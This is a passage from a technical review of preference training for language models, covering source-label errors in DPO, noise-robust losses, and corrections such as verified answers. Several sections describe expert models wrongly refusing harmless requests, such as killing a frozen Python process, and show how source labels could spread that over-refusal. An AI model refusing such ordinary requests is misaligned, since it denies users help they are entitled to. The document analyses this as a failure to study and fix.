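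Removing the reference creates a problem in theory, though. By the same derivation as before, the best model for the first comparison alone would be proportional to $(p_{\mathrm{data}}/p_{\theta_t})^{1/\alpha}$. Won and colleagues obtained this same ratio distribution when they removed the reference, and it differs from the dataset's distribution. As the current model approaches the dataset's distribution, the ratio approaches 1 for every response, including nonsense. The second comparison and limited training presumably keep the model from reaching that result. In practice, T-SPIN used a quarter of the examples and matched or exceeded SFT on the full training set. It also remained more stable than SPIN from round to round.

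The two papers share a first author and most of their research group, and both test Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, so they aren't independent evidence against SPIN.

### Learning one person's style

If source labels reward style, they can be used to teach a style on purpose. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), adapts a model to one user from a few examples of that person's writing. It ranks these examples above outputs from successive checkpoints of the model, so training keeps producing new rejected responses and the user doesn't have to compare responses.

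In a user study, participants chose email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and provided demonstrations. They then compared emails from five methods on two tasks held back for testing. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. SFT on the same kind of demonstrations won 55.5%, prompting with a few examples won 51.6%, prompts that the participants had written and refined themselves won 46.9%, and prompting without examples won 27.3%. DITTO's lead over each alternative was statistically significant. On existing collections of writing, DITTO also did significantly better than the other methods, except on the CMCC dataset, where its lead over GPT with a few examples was not significant.

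With only a few demonstrations rather than unlimited data, the density-ratio formula gives no assurance that the model will learn the user's tone. It could instead learn to recognise the demonstrations by their topics or the names they mention. DITTO's 13-point lead over SFT on new tasks suggests that the model learned something more general. DITTO also has an advantage over CoMerge because the user's way of writing is what the user wants, so rewarding the model for telling the two sources apart is close to rewarding it for doing the task well. In CoMerge, a mathematics expert model's phrasing is at best incidental to its mathematics.

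## How often the source label is wrong

A source label is right only if the expert wrote the better response to that prompt. Developers don't check this when they build the pairs, so the error rate has to be estimated afterward. In CoMerge's pairs for its Gemma model, an AI judge scored the rejected response higher about 22% of the time. Pairs with no real difference in quality may be even more common. DPO can tolerate many random errors, but errors in source labels tend to be systematic, and adding more data doesn't remove them.

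### Reversed, tied and nearly tied pairs

In a reversed pair, the rejected response is the better one. In a tied pair, the two responses are equally good or equally bad, so there is no correct order. The difference can also be marginal. The label may then be right, but DPO starts by giving the pair as much weight as one with an obvious winner. These invented examples show each case:

| Case | Prompt | Expert's response (chosen) | Merged model's response (rejected) |
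|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed: the expert makes a mistake | What is 15% of 80? | 15 | 12 |
| Reversed: the expert refuses a harmless request | How do I kill a frozen Python process? | A refusal to help with killing | The right command |
| Tied: both acceptable | Name a prime number between 20 and 30. | 23 | 29 |
| Tied: both bad | What is 17 × 24? | 398 | 418 |
| Marginal difference | Why is the sky blue? | A correct explanation | The same explanation with one redundant sentence |

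The expert may rarely repeat the percentage error, but the refusal is more likely to recur. A safety expert that has learned to refuse requests about killing may also refuse many harmless questions that use the word, and all those pairs would have the same wrong label.

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sorted 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged the same responses. The annotators were unanimous on 42% and split on 46%, and most of them called the other 12% a tie. More than half of the pairs therefore had no agreed order for a label to match.

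### An expert at 80% and a merged model at 70%

Suppose an expert answers 80% of prompts correctly, a merged model answers 70% correctly, and every answer is either right or wrong. The number of bad labels depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts. If their errors are independent, the expert is right and the merged model wrong on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of prompts, and the merged model is right and the expert wrong on 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. If the merged model is right only where the expert is also right, the second figure falls to zero.

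| | Independent errors | Merged model right only where the expert is |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert right (correctly ordered) | 24% | 10% |
| Only the merged model right (reversed) | 14% | 0% |
| Both right (tied) | 56% | 70% |
| Both wrong (tied) | 6% | 20% |
| Correctly ordered minus reversed | 10 points | 10 points |

Ties make up 62% of the pairs in one column and 90% in the other. The net signal is 10 points in both, and would be for any other overlap, because prompts that both models get right count towards both accuracies and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

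Reversed pairs can make the same net signal harder to learn from. In either column, correctly ordered pairs should outnumber reversed ones by about 100 out of 1,000, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 19 pairs when errors are independent and about 9 when no pairs are reversed. A developer would need roughly four times as many pairs with independent errors to get an equally reliable signal.

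Real pairs probably fall between the two columns. A merged model contains a scaled-down version of its expert's weight changes, so the two should fail on many of the same prompts. But sampling makes individual answers vary. If the expert solves a problem 90% of the time and the merged model solves it 80% of the time, 18% of the pairs for that problem will be correctly ordered and 8% will be reversed. Reversed pairs can therefore occur even if the expert is better on every prompt.

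### What judges have measured

Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, score both responses in each of their 5,000 Gemma pairs on a 10-point scale. The rejected response scored higher in 1,086 pairs, or 21.7%. In 415 of those, or 8.3% of all pairs, it scored at least three points higher. The other 671 had smaller gaps and are more likely to include close calls.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many pairs had equal scores, so the remaining 3,914 pairs include any ties as well as the expert's wins. If a quarter of all pairs were ties, for example, the expert would have won only 53% of the comparisons. They also took this measurement only for the smallest of their three base models, and their larger experts may make fewer mistakes.

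The judge makes mistakes too. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. All three favoured the response shown second, even though the order was random, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. The study left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so judges may do better on mathematics and code.

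Even a fairly good judge can distort the estimate. If DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered 10% of pairs wrongly at random, a measured rate of 21.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 15%. If it ordered 20% wrongly, the true rate would be about 3%. This calculation ignores ties and assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the expert's. A judge that shares the expert's preferences, such as for cautious refusals, would instead miss some reversed pairs and make the estimate too low.

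Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, give an example of a judge's error from UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 rated. The prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requires a short answer with no surrounding sentence. One response, "LaVern Baker", was exactly right. GPT-4 rated it 2.75 but gave 3.25 to a response that named Cher and added an unrelated question about a poem.

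Other kinds of preference labels have similar rates of disagreement. Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 22.9% of 8,000 pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, above 25%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a lower range, 5% to 20%, for most human annotation. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that Geng and colleagues assigned by model size.

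These figures come from different data and different judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that source labels aren't unusually noisy by error rate alone.

### Domains where the merged model beat its expert

Source labels are hardest to defend where the expert isn't even better on average. Zheng and colleagues tested three base models in five domains each, and tuned Task Arithmetic scored below the expert in 12 of the 15 cases. The table shows the other three, with 1.0 as the expert's level:

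| Base model and domain | Task Arithmetic, tuned | CoMerge | AdaMerging, adapted | Full-parameter DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 1.0118 | 1.0048 | 1.0108 | 1.0521 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 1.0358 | 1.0001 | 0.9407 | 0.9423 |
| Gemma-2-2b, multilingual | 1.0003 | 0.9634 | 0.9632 | 0.9473 |

If, for illustration, the 3B coding expert solved 60% of problems, the merge would solve 62.1%. Reversed pairs from those two models would then outnumber correctly ordered ones by 2.1 percentage points, so the labels would, on balance, favour incorrect code.

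CoMerge scored lower than Task Arithmetic in all three cases, but higher in nine of the other twelve. On the two Llama models, its coding score was almost identical to the expert's. This is what we would expect if the labels had pulled a better merge back towards a weaker expert.

Other results in the table make that explanation doubtful. AdaMerging, which uses no preference labels, also fell below Task Arithmetic in all three cases, so the cause could be the compression or the prompts it shares with CoMerge. Full-parameter DPO trained on the same kind of pairs as CoMerge and beat the 8B coding expert by 5%, so preferring an expert's responses doesn't necessarily limit a model to the expert's level. The 0.0070 gap between CoMerge and Task Arithmetic on the 8B model is too small to interpret from single runs.

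The rejected responses came from the untuned merge, not the tuned one in the table, and Zheng and colleagues don't report the untuned merge's benchmark scores. That merge may have been worse than the expert even in these three cases. If so, the labels were right more often than the table suggests.

### What random errors do to DPO

Suppose the correct response in every pair is clear, but someone flips each label at random with probability $e$. Let $m$ be the DPO margin in favour of the better response. The average loss is then

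$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

and its slope with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$. At the start of training, $m = 0$ and the slope is $-(1-2e)/2$, compared with $-1/2$ for clean labels. Random flips therefore shrink the initial gradient by a factor of $1-2e$. Training stops increasing the margin once the slope reaches zero, which happens at

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

| Labels flipped | Initial gradient, relative to clean labels | Largest learnable margin |
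|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no limit |
| 10% | 80% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, DPO still moves in the right direction on average, but the flipped labels slow it down and limit the margin it can reach. This limit may not matter in a short run. For example, training that would have stopped at a margin of 1.0 anyway can still get there with 20% of labels flipped, but not with 30%.

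When the better response isn't always clear, flips also blur the distinction between slightly better and much better. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, model each label as having its own reliability. If every label has the same reliability, $1-e$, and $d$ is the true difference in reward, their formula gives the probability that the label favours the better response as

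$$\frac12 + \left(\frac12 - e\right)\tanh\frac{d}{2}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a true difference of 1 looks like 0.57 and a true difference of 3 looks like 1.22, so the larger difference shrinks by a greater proportion.

Luo and colleagues also prove that it is often impossible to tell from a single label whether it has been flipped. Even if a test is given the true difference $d$, and the prior odds of a flip are even, it must be wrong with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This minimum is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3.

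The cap on the margin assumes that the model can't memorise individual pairs, which is more plausible when training CoMerge's few coefficients than when training all the model's parameters.

Im and Li studied when random flips stop mattering. They represent prompts as points on a high-dimensional sphere, gathered in two clusters with opposite correct preferences, and measure how often the trained model orders a new pair wrongly. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays near zero for flip rates up to

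$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. The square root falls from 0.21 with 100 pairs to 0.04 with 5,000, so more data raises the tolerable flip rate towards one half. The $O$ hides a constant, so the formula doesn't give an exact limit for any real dataset. Loose or overlapping clusters require far more pairs.

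The guarantee covers the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. Im and Li show that it also holds, with small adjustments, when close pairs are more likely to be mislabeled than clear ones. This is more realistic than assuming uniform flips, but these errors still average out over many similar pairs, and errors in source labels may not.

### Why source-label errors are different

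Random flips can't be predicted from the text, so with 20% of labels flipped, no model can predict more than 80% of the labels on new pairs, however well it judges quality. A source label always identifies the writer correctly, even when it is wrong about quality, so a model that learns to recognise the expert's writing can predict every label, including those on reversed pairs. The cap of $\log((1-e)/e)$ on the margin doesn't apply, because the ideal margin depends on the density ratio between the two sources, not on the share of reversed pairs. Even if DPO orders nearly all the pairs as labelled, a developer can't conclude that the labels are right about quality.

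When two responses are tied in quality, the source label always favors the expert. Human labels on tied pairs would cancel out, but source labels consistently train the model toward whatever distinguishes the expert's writing. Ties have little effect only when nothing distinguishes the two responses, as in Geng and colleagues' test, where both had three bold headings.

The most serious problem is that reversed pairs can collect in one kind of prompt. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 safety pairs, 800 from harmful requests and 200 from harmless requests that sound alarming. The expert correctly refuses 95% of the harmful requests and the merged model refuses 80%. But the expert also refuses 30% of the harmless ones, while the merged model refuses only 10%. With independent errors, these invented figures give:

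| Requests | Correctly ordered | Reversed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 harmful | 152 | 32 | 616 |
| 200 harmless | 14 | 54 | 132 |
| All 1,000 | 166 | 86 | 748 |

Correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones almost two to one over the whole dataset, but among harmless requests, reversed pairs outnumber correctly ordered ones almost four to one. Training on these labels would teach the model to refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. If the same number of errors were spread at random over the pairs in which one response is better, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones for both harmful and harmless requests. Collecting ten times as many pairs would only teach the model more consistently to refuse harmless requests.

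Some researchers now simulate label errors that follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a logistic model to calculate how likely each pair's label is to flip, based on the pair's features, and flips the labels whose probability is high enough. The researchers adjust the model to reach a chosen overall flip rate, then train language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the resulting data. Luo and colleagues report that flips tied to an irrelevant feature bias the direction DPO learns as well as weakening the signal.

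### Experiments with noisy labels

Most controlled experiments flip labels at random, so they are a better guide to human mistakes than to errors in source labels. Even random flips damage DPO considerably. In the newest study, Luo and colleagues report that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows.

Cho and colleagues provide more detailed figures. They flipped 5% to 30% of the labels at random, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared its responses with those of a model that DPO had trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means that the flips did no net harm. The table shows three variants of DPO that never reverse an individual label:

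| Labels flipped | Dr.DPO | γ-PO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| 10% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 43.1% | 43.8% | 35.0% |
| 30% | 33.8% | 31.3% | 26.9% |

The test has only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 5.6 points. The losses at 10% could be due to chance, but those at 30% are too large and consistent to be. The comparison includes plain DPO only as the clean baseline, so its own decline could be larger or smaller.

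They also tested ties by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal ratings. Their method, PLC-DPO, tries to recognise tied and reversed pairs during training. Its win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%, which suggests that ties hurt DPO more than they hurt PLC-DPO. The win rate doesn't show how much DPO itself declined, because both models changed with the data. The largest share of added ties was less than half of the 62% in the example with independent errors.

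Wrong labels seem to harm training on safety data as well. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safety preferences, and tested on clean pairs. Every method got worse as flips increased, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to them.

For close pairs, it may matter whether both responses are good or both are bad. Lee and colleagues took the third of UltraFeedback's prompts whose four responses varied most in quality, then divided the remaining prompts into those with better and worse responses on average. They measured quality by similarity to an answer from GPT-4o and kept the original labels for training. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the AlpacaEval win rates were:

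| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Similar quality, good responses | 17.7% |
| Similar quality, poor responses | 11.6% |
| Widely varying quality | 8.6% |
| Random third | 13.5% |
| Full dataset | 18.2% |

Training on the good responses of similar quality nearly matched training on the full dataset, with a third of the prompts. With Mistral-7B, however, all the DPO win rates were between 6.7% and 7.2%, so the advantage doesn't hold for every model. The poor result for widely varying responses is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' finding that larger quality gaps help up to a point. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues compared different pairs of source models, while Lee and colleagues selected groups of prompts from a single dataset, and those groups may differ in topic and difficulty as well as quality gap.

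UltraFeedback's ratings can reflect a small but real difference between two responses of similar quality. A source label doesn't measure that difference, so when both responses are good, the label is useful only if the expert's habits are worth copying.

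## Attempts to correct wrong labels

To correct wrong source labels, Zheng and colleagues had a strong model check CoMerge's pairs in three different ways. None improved the merged model, and the most aggressive one made it clearly worse. Other researchers change how DPO treats its labels, but most of their methods assume that errors are random or rely on the model being trained to detect them. Errors in source labels follow patterns in the expert's outputs, so correcting them usually takes evidence from outside the pairs, such as a known answer or a unit test.

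### Relabelling and filtering with a judge

Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for the 5,000 Gemma pairs to build three corrected datasets, then trained the merging coefficients again on each. In the table, a disagreement is a pair whose rejected response scored higher, and a large one has a gap of at least three points:

| Training data | Pairs changed | Average normalised performance |
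|---|---|---|
| Original source labels | 0 | 0.9338 |
| Every disagreement flipped | 1,086 | 0.9152 |
| Only large disagreements flipped | 415 | 0.9322 |
| Large disagreements dropped | 415 | 0.9281 |

The score of 0.9338 is the best of three runs on the original labels, which averaged 0.9321 with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Compared with that average, flipping the 415 large disagreements made no difference. Dropping the same pairs lowered the score by 0.0040, nearly three standard deviations, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and Zheng and colleagues report a single result for each corrected dataset. Flipping all 1,086 pairs lowered the score by 0.0169, or twelve standard deviations, which is far too much to attribute to the seed and puts the result below the tuned Task Arithmetic merge's 0.9229.

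The two results for the 415 pairs also look noisy, because dropping the pairs did more harm than flipping them. Dropping a pair removes its influence on the coefficients, while flipping it reverses that influence, so flipping should have about twice the effect, whether good or bad.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that general quality scores don't correspond well to evidence of interference, which is the signal needed for merging. For example, a judge might prefer the merged model's response for its fuller explanation and overlook that it has lost a format the expert had learned. If this mismatch were the only cause, a flip should do about as much harm whether the judge's scores were far apart or close. The 415 flips with scores at least three points apart would then have caused a loss of roughly 0.0065, or 38% of the loss from all 1,086. They caused no measurable loss, so nearly all the harm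 seems to have come from the other 671 flips, where the scores were closer.

Judge error fits this pattern better, because a judge is most likely to be wrong about close calls. Flipping the label wherever the judge disagrees amounts to replacing the source labels with the judge's. With no ties and independent errors, a judge and source labels that disagree on 21.7% of pairs are equally accurate when each is wrong on 12.4% of all pairs. If the judge is wrong more often than that, the source labels must be wrong less often, and relabelling makes the data worse.

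The flips may also have harmed training by weakening a consistent contrast. The original labels favour the expert's response in all 5,000 pairs. Flipping 1,086 labels reverses more than a fifth of the pairs and cuts the initial push towards the expert's writing to 57% of its original strength, while flipping 415 leaves 83%. This explanation also predicts that the larger correction does more harm, but it predicts that dropping pairs is safer than flipping them, which is the opposite of what the measured scores show. Flipping 1,086 pairs at random would help to separate the explanations, but Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test. If random flips did no more harm than the judge's, the judge's choices would have contained little useful information.

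A similar correction did much less damage in Geng and colleagues' experiment. They relabeled their pairs from Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.5B with GPT-4o, which reversed 19.5% of the labels given by the model-size rule. Tülu's average rose from 57.2 before training to 63.4 with the rule's labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. The reversals reduced the gain only from 6.2 points to 5.7, so a perfectly consistent contrast isn't always essential. Consistency may matter more in CoMerge, which had about one-fiftieth as many pairs.

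GPT-4o's labels gave better results than the rule's on some benchmarks. The model trained on them scored 62.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared with 57.7 for the rule. It also did slightly better on IFEval (79.5 against 78.6) but worse on MATH (40.6 against 42.6). Geng and colleagues found the two sets of labels comparable except on AlpacaEval 2, where the rule did better. They suspect that GPT-4o favours long responses. The model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per response on AlpacaEval 2, which penalises length. Relabelling may have replaced some of the source models' tendencies with GPT-4o's.

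### Losses that allow for random flips

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two according to an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\ell_{\text{conservative}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

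This is a form of label smoothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training treats each label as 80% likely to be correct instead of certain. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 1.39, and training reduces the margin of any pair above that. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would impose the same limit on average, so smoothing adds to the effect of wrong labels. If 20% of the labels really are wrong, the errors and the smoothing together lower the limit to 0.75. Smoothing helps by keeping the model from becoming very confident about any single pair, including a mislabelled one.

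Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robust loss is $1.33\,\ell(m) - 0.33\,\ell(-m)$. For pairs in which the model favours the better response by a margin of 1, the DPO loss with clean labels would be 0.313. Under the robust loss, a correctly labelled pair contributes −0.020 and a flipped one 1.647. If 80% are correct and 20% flipped, the average is again 0.313. The correction is unbiased in that the effects of flipped labels cancel out over many pairs, whatever the margin.

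The weight each loss gives to a pair's update shows how differently they behave (all with $\varepsilon = 0.2$):

| Margin in favour of the labelled response | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

The robust loss adds a constant 1/3 to DPO's weight on each pair. This strengthens the update in the right direction when the label is correct but in the wrong direction when it is flipped, so the method relies on most pairs being correct. Because the weight never falls below 1/3, the loss on a single pair has no minimum, and a model that can memorise individual pairs could keep lowering it indefinitely.

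In the setting that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse, correcting for flipped labels also takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as training on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Their theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

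The first test of the robust loss used a task with a known reward. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true score. The training data included only pairs with a clear difference in score, and 40% of the labels were flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for the robust loss, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with Llama-2-7B and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, the robust loss improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

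Cho and colleagues compared conservative DPO with plain DPO using three models and seven test sets. Conservative DPO won fewer than half of the comparisons in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and test set. Cho and colleagues also tested a method called rDPO, but they credit it to a different paper, so their results don't settle how well Chowdhury and colleagues' loss works.

### Why these losses miss source-label errors

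Both losses treat wrong labels as random errors that could affect any pair. In the earlier safety example, though, the labels for harmless but alarming requests ranked a refusal above a good answer in 54 of 68 pairs (79%).

The robust loss assumes that the truth is more one-sided than the labels, because random flips pull every majority towards 50%. If the labels favour a response with probability $q$, the loss trains the model as if the true preference were

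$$q' = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correction raises the preference for refusing harmless requests from $q = 0.79$ to $q' = 0.99$. Smoothing lowers it to 0.68, which still favours refusing. Neither loss favours the good answer for any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

These wrong labels are hard to correct because the data would be the same if the alarming requests really were dangerous and the expert were right to refuse them. Any method that uses only the prompts, responses and source labels would therefore have to produce the same model in both cases. Randomly flipped labels are easier to correct because similar pairs contradict one another and the majority is usually right, whereas on these requests the majority is wrong.

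### Weighting each pair separately

Several methods from 2026 replace the single flip rate with a judgement about each pair. Zheng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for CoMerge, using either soft confidence weights or judges that check specifically for interference.

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, treats each pair as possibly correct, flipped or tied. Its evidence is the margin of the model in training. It subtracts the running average of recent margins, divides by their standard deviation to get a standardised margin $z$, and calculates three weights:

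$$q_{\text{correct}} \propto \pi_c\, e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flipped}} \propto \pi_f\, e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tied}} \propto \pi_t\, e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

The constants $\pi$ set the starting preference for each possibility, and the temperatures $\tau$ control how quickly the weights respond to $z$. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins mean little at first. It then corrects a pair more strongly when one of the three weights dominates.

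If all the constants are equal and both temperatures are 1, a pair two standard deviations below the average gets a 96% weight on "flipped". Because $z$ is relative, the model's margin may still support that pair's label. For example, if the average margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of +1 has $z = -2$. Some pairs will be well below average even in a dataset with perfect labels, so the method may weaken or reverse correct labels.

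PLC-DPO nevertheless did well on ordinary preference data. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. It beat DPO on all seven test sets with Qwen2.5-7B but lost on two of them with the 1.5B model. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred PLC-DPO's responses to DPO's on both test sets it judged.

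These results may not carry over to source labels, because the model's margin does not reliably show which of them are wrong. An expert's wrong answer would look correctly labelled if it were written in the expert's usual style, while a right answer in an unusual style might look mislabelled. The method could then remove the pairs that teach the model that correctness matters more than style.

Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own reliability weight, so the trained model's predictions can override labels they contradict. They also claim a theoretical guarantee that the method recovers flipped comparisons when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The method has the same difficulty with source labels, because the predictions of a model that has learned to recognise the expert's writing rarely contradict those labels.

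FA-DPO, one of the methods in Luo and colleagues' comparison, is closer to what is needed for source labels. It uses features of each pair to predict whether the label is flipped, so it could in principle learn that labels are unreliable when a harmless request contains an alarming word. Luo and colleagues note that its guarantee holds only if its model of the errors is right. A developer would need some independent evidence about which refusals were mistakes.

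*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) makes clear how much work such weights would have to do. It multiplies the loss by a weight $g^+$ when the label favours one response and $g^-$ when it favours the other. If the labels favour the first response with probability $q$, the loss is lowest at a margin of

$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

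so the right ratio of weights can cancel any distortion in the labels. In the refusal example, the first term is $\log(54/14) = 1.35$ in favour of refusing. Reaching an equally strong preference for answering would require each of the 14 correct pairs to count about 15 times as much as each of the 54 reversed ones. The paper learns its weights in an outer loop around DPO training and proves that, under ideal conditions, they recover the solution for clean labels. For source labels, the hard part is finding an outer objective that can tell a good refusal from a bad one.

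A pair's label can also be partly right. *PORT* (2026) criticises methods that apply one correction to every token in a response, or discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are misleading. It adjusts the weights of individual tokens instead. This could suit an expert's response that contains a calculation worth learning after a stock introduction that isn't, provided the method can distinguish the two.

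### Merging checkpoints between rounds

When DPO runs for several rounds, errors can build up because each round normally uses the previous round's model as its reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, use a merged model as the reference instead. They take the weighted average of all the checkpoints so far,

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

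and learn the weights $\alpha_t$ from the preference pairs while the checkpoints stay frozen. An extra term in the loss rewards spreading the weight over several checkpoints.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, the current model wrote new responses, a reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue flipped a share of the resulting labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained models with the SFT model they had started from:

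| Labels flipped | After round 1 (both methods) | Ordinary DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The merged reference helped at every noise level, and it added 6.9 points even when no labels were flipped. Much of its benefit therefore seems to come from making repeated training more stable rather than from resisting wrong labels. With half the labels flipped, the pairs contained no information, and neither method improved on the SFT model.

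With 10% of labels flipped, the learned average of the checkpoints had a win rate of 68.4%, compared with 65.9% for Chowdhury and colleagues' robust loss and 63.7% for a plain average. Without the extra term, the learned average tended to put nearly all its weight on one checkpoint, and its win rate was 63.0%. Fu and Xue tried six strengths for this term and report the best, so 68.4% may be slightly too high.

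Averaging checkpoints can cancel errors that differ from round to round. But if the same expert wrote the chosen responses in every round, all the checkpoints would have learned to prefer the expert's mistakes, and their average would too.

### Checking responses against known answers

Responses in mathematics and code can be checked without relying on a model's judgment. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes using such checks for a 111-billion-parameter model that, like CoMerge's, began as a merge of experts. Cohere merged six experts, then trained the result further, partly to repair faults that merging had introduced. For mathematics, it preferred responses with the correct answer to those without. For code, it preferred programs that passed all their unit tests to those that failed. For instruction following, it preferred responses that obeyed every instruction to those that missed one.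 It then dropped any pair whose preferred response got the lower score from its reward model.

In this last step, a model could only remove pairs, so every remaining pair had passed both checks. Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to filter CoMerge's pairs without such a first check.

Cohere found that correct solutions were critical in preference training, whereas SFT did well without strict standards of correctness. One likely reason is that a flawed solution can still show the model sound steps and a useful format. When the labels in a preference pair are reversed, DPO also trains the model away from the right answer.

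In the earlier example, the expert is right 80% of the time and the merged model 70%, with independent errors. Checking the source labels on 1,000 pairs would find 240 where only the expert is right and 140 where only the merged model is. A developer could keep the 240 and discard the rest, but every chosen response would still come from the expert, so training could still reward the expert's style.

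Flipping the 140 reversed pairs and keeping them is better. The expert wrote the chosen response in only 63% of the resulting 380 pairs, and the chosen response is correct in all of them. In the earlier example, where style and correctness are independent, this would cut the reward for the expert's style from 2.23 to about 0.43. Sampling several responses to each prompt would turn some ties into usable pairs.

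Tied pairs can also be useful without choosing a winner. Cohere trained its reward model with a target probability of 0.5 for reliably tied pairs and 0.999 for other reliable pairs. With a target of 0.5, the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score, so training discourages a preference for either.

These checks can miss errors. A solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. Cohere relied on models to verify solutions to some mathematics problems, which reintroduces the risk of judge error. Unit tests also cannot establish whether a refusal was justified, so verified answers are least available for refusals, where an expert's systematic mistakes may matter most.

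## Where the rejected response should come from

Corrections and reweighting are meant to repair an existing pair. A developer can also change the source of the rejected response, which mattered more in CoMerge than any relabelling. Taking rejected responses from the base model instead of the merged model hurt results nearly four times as much as leaving them out. The evidence favours rejected responses that the model being trained might have written itself. There is also a good argument for taking both responses in a pair from the same source, but no clean experiment has tested this.

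### Rejecting the base model's outputs

Zheng and colleagues tested the base model as a source of rejected responses for their 8B merge. They kept the prompts, the experts' responses, the number of pairs and the training settings the same.

| Domain | Merged model's outputs rejected | Base model's outputs rejected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.9952 | 0.8138 | −0.1814 |
| Safety | 1.0340 | 0.9759 | −0.0581 |
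| Multilingual | 0.9687 | 0.9365 | −0.0322 |
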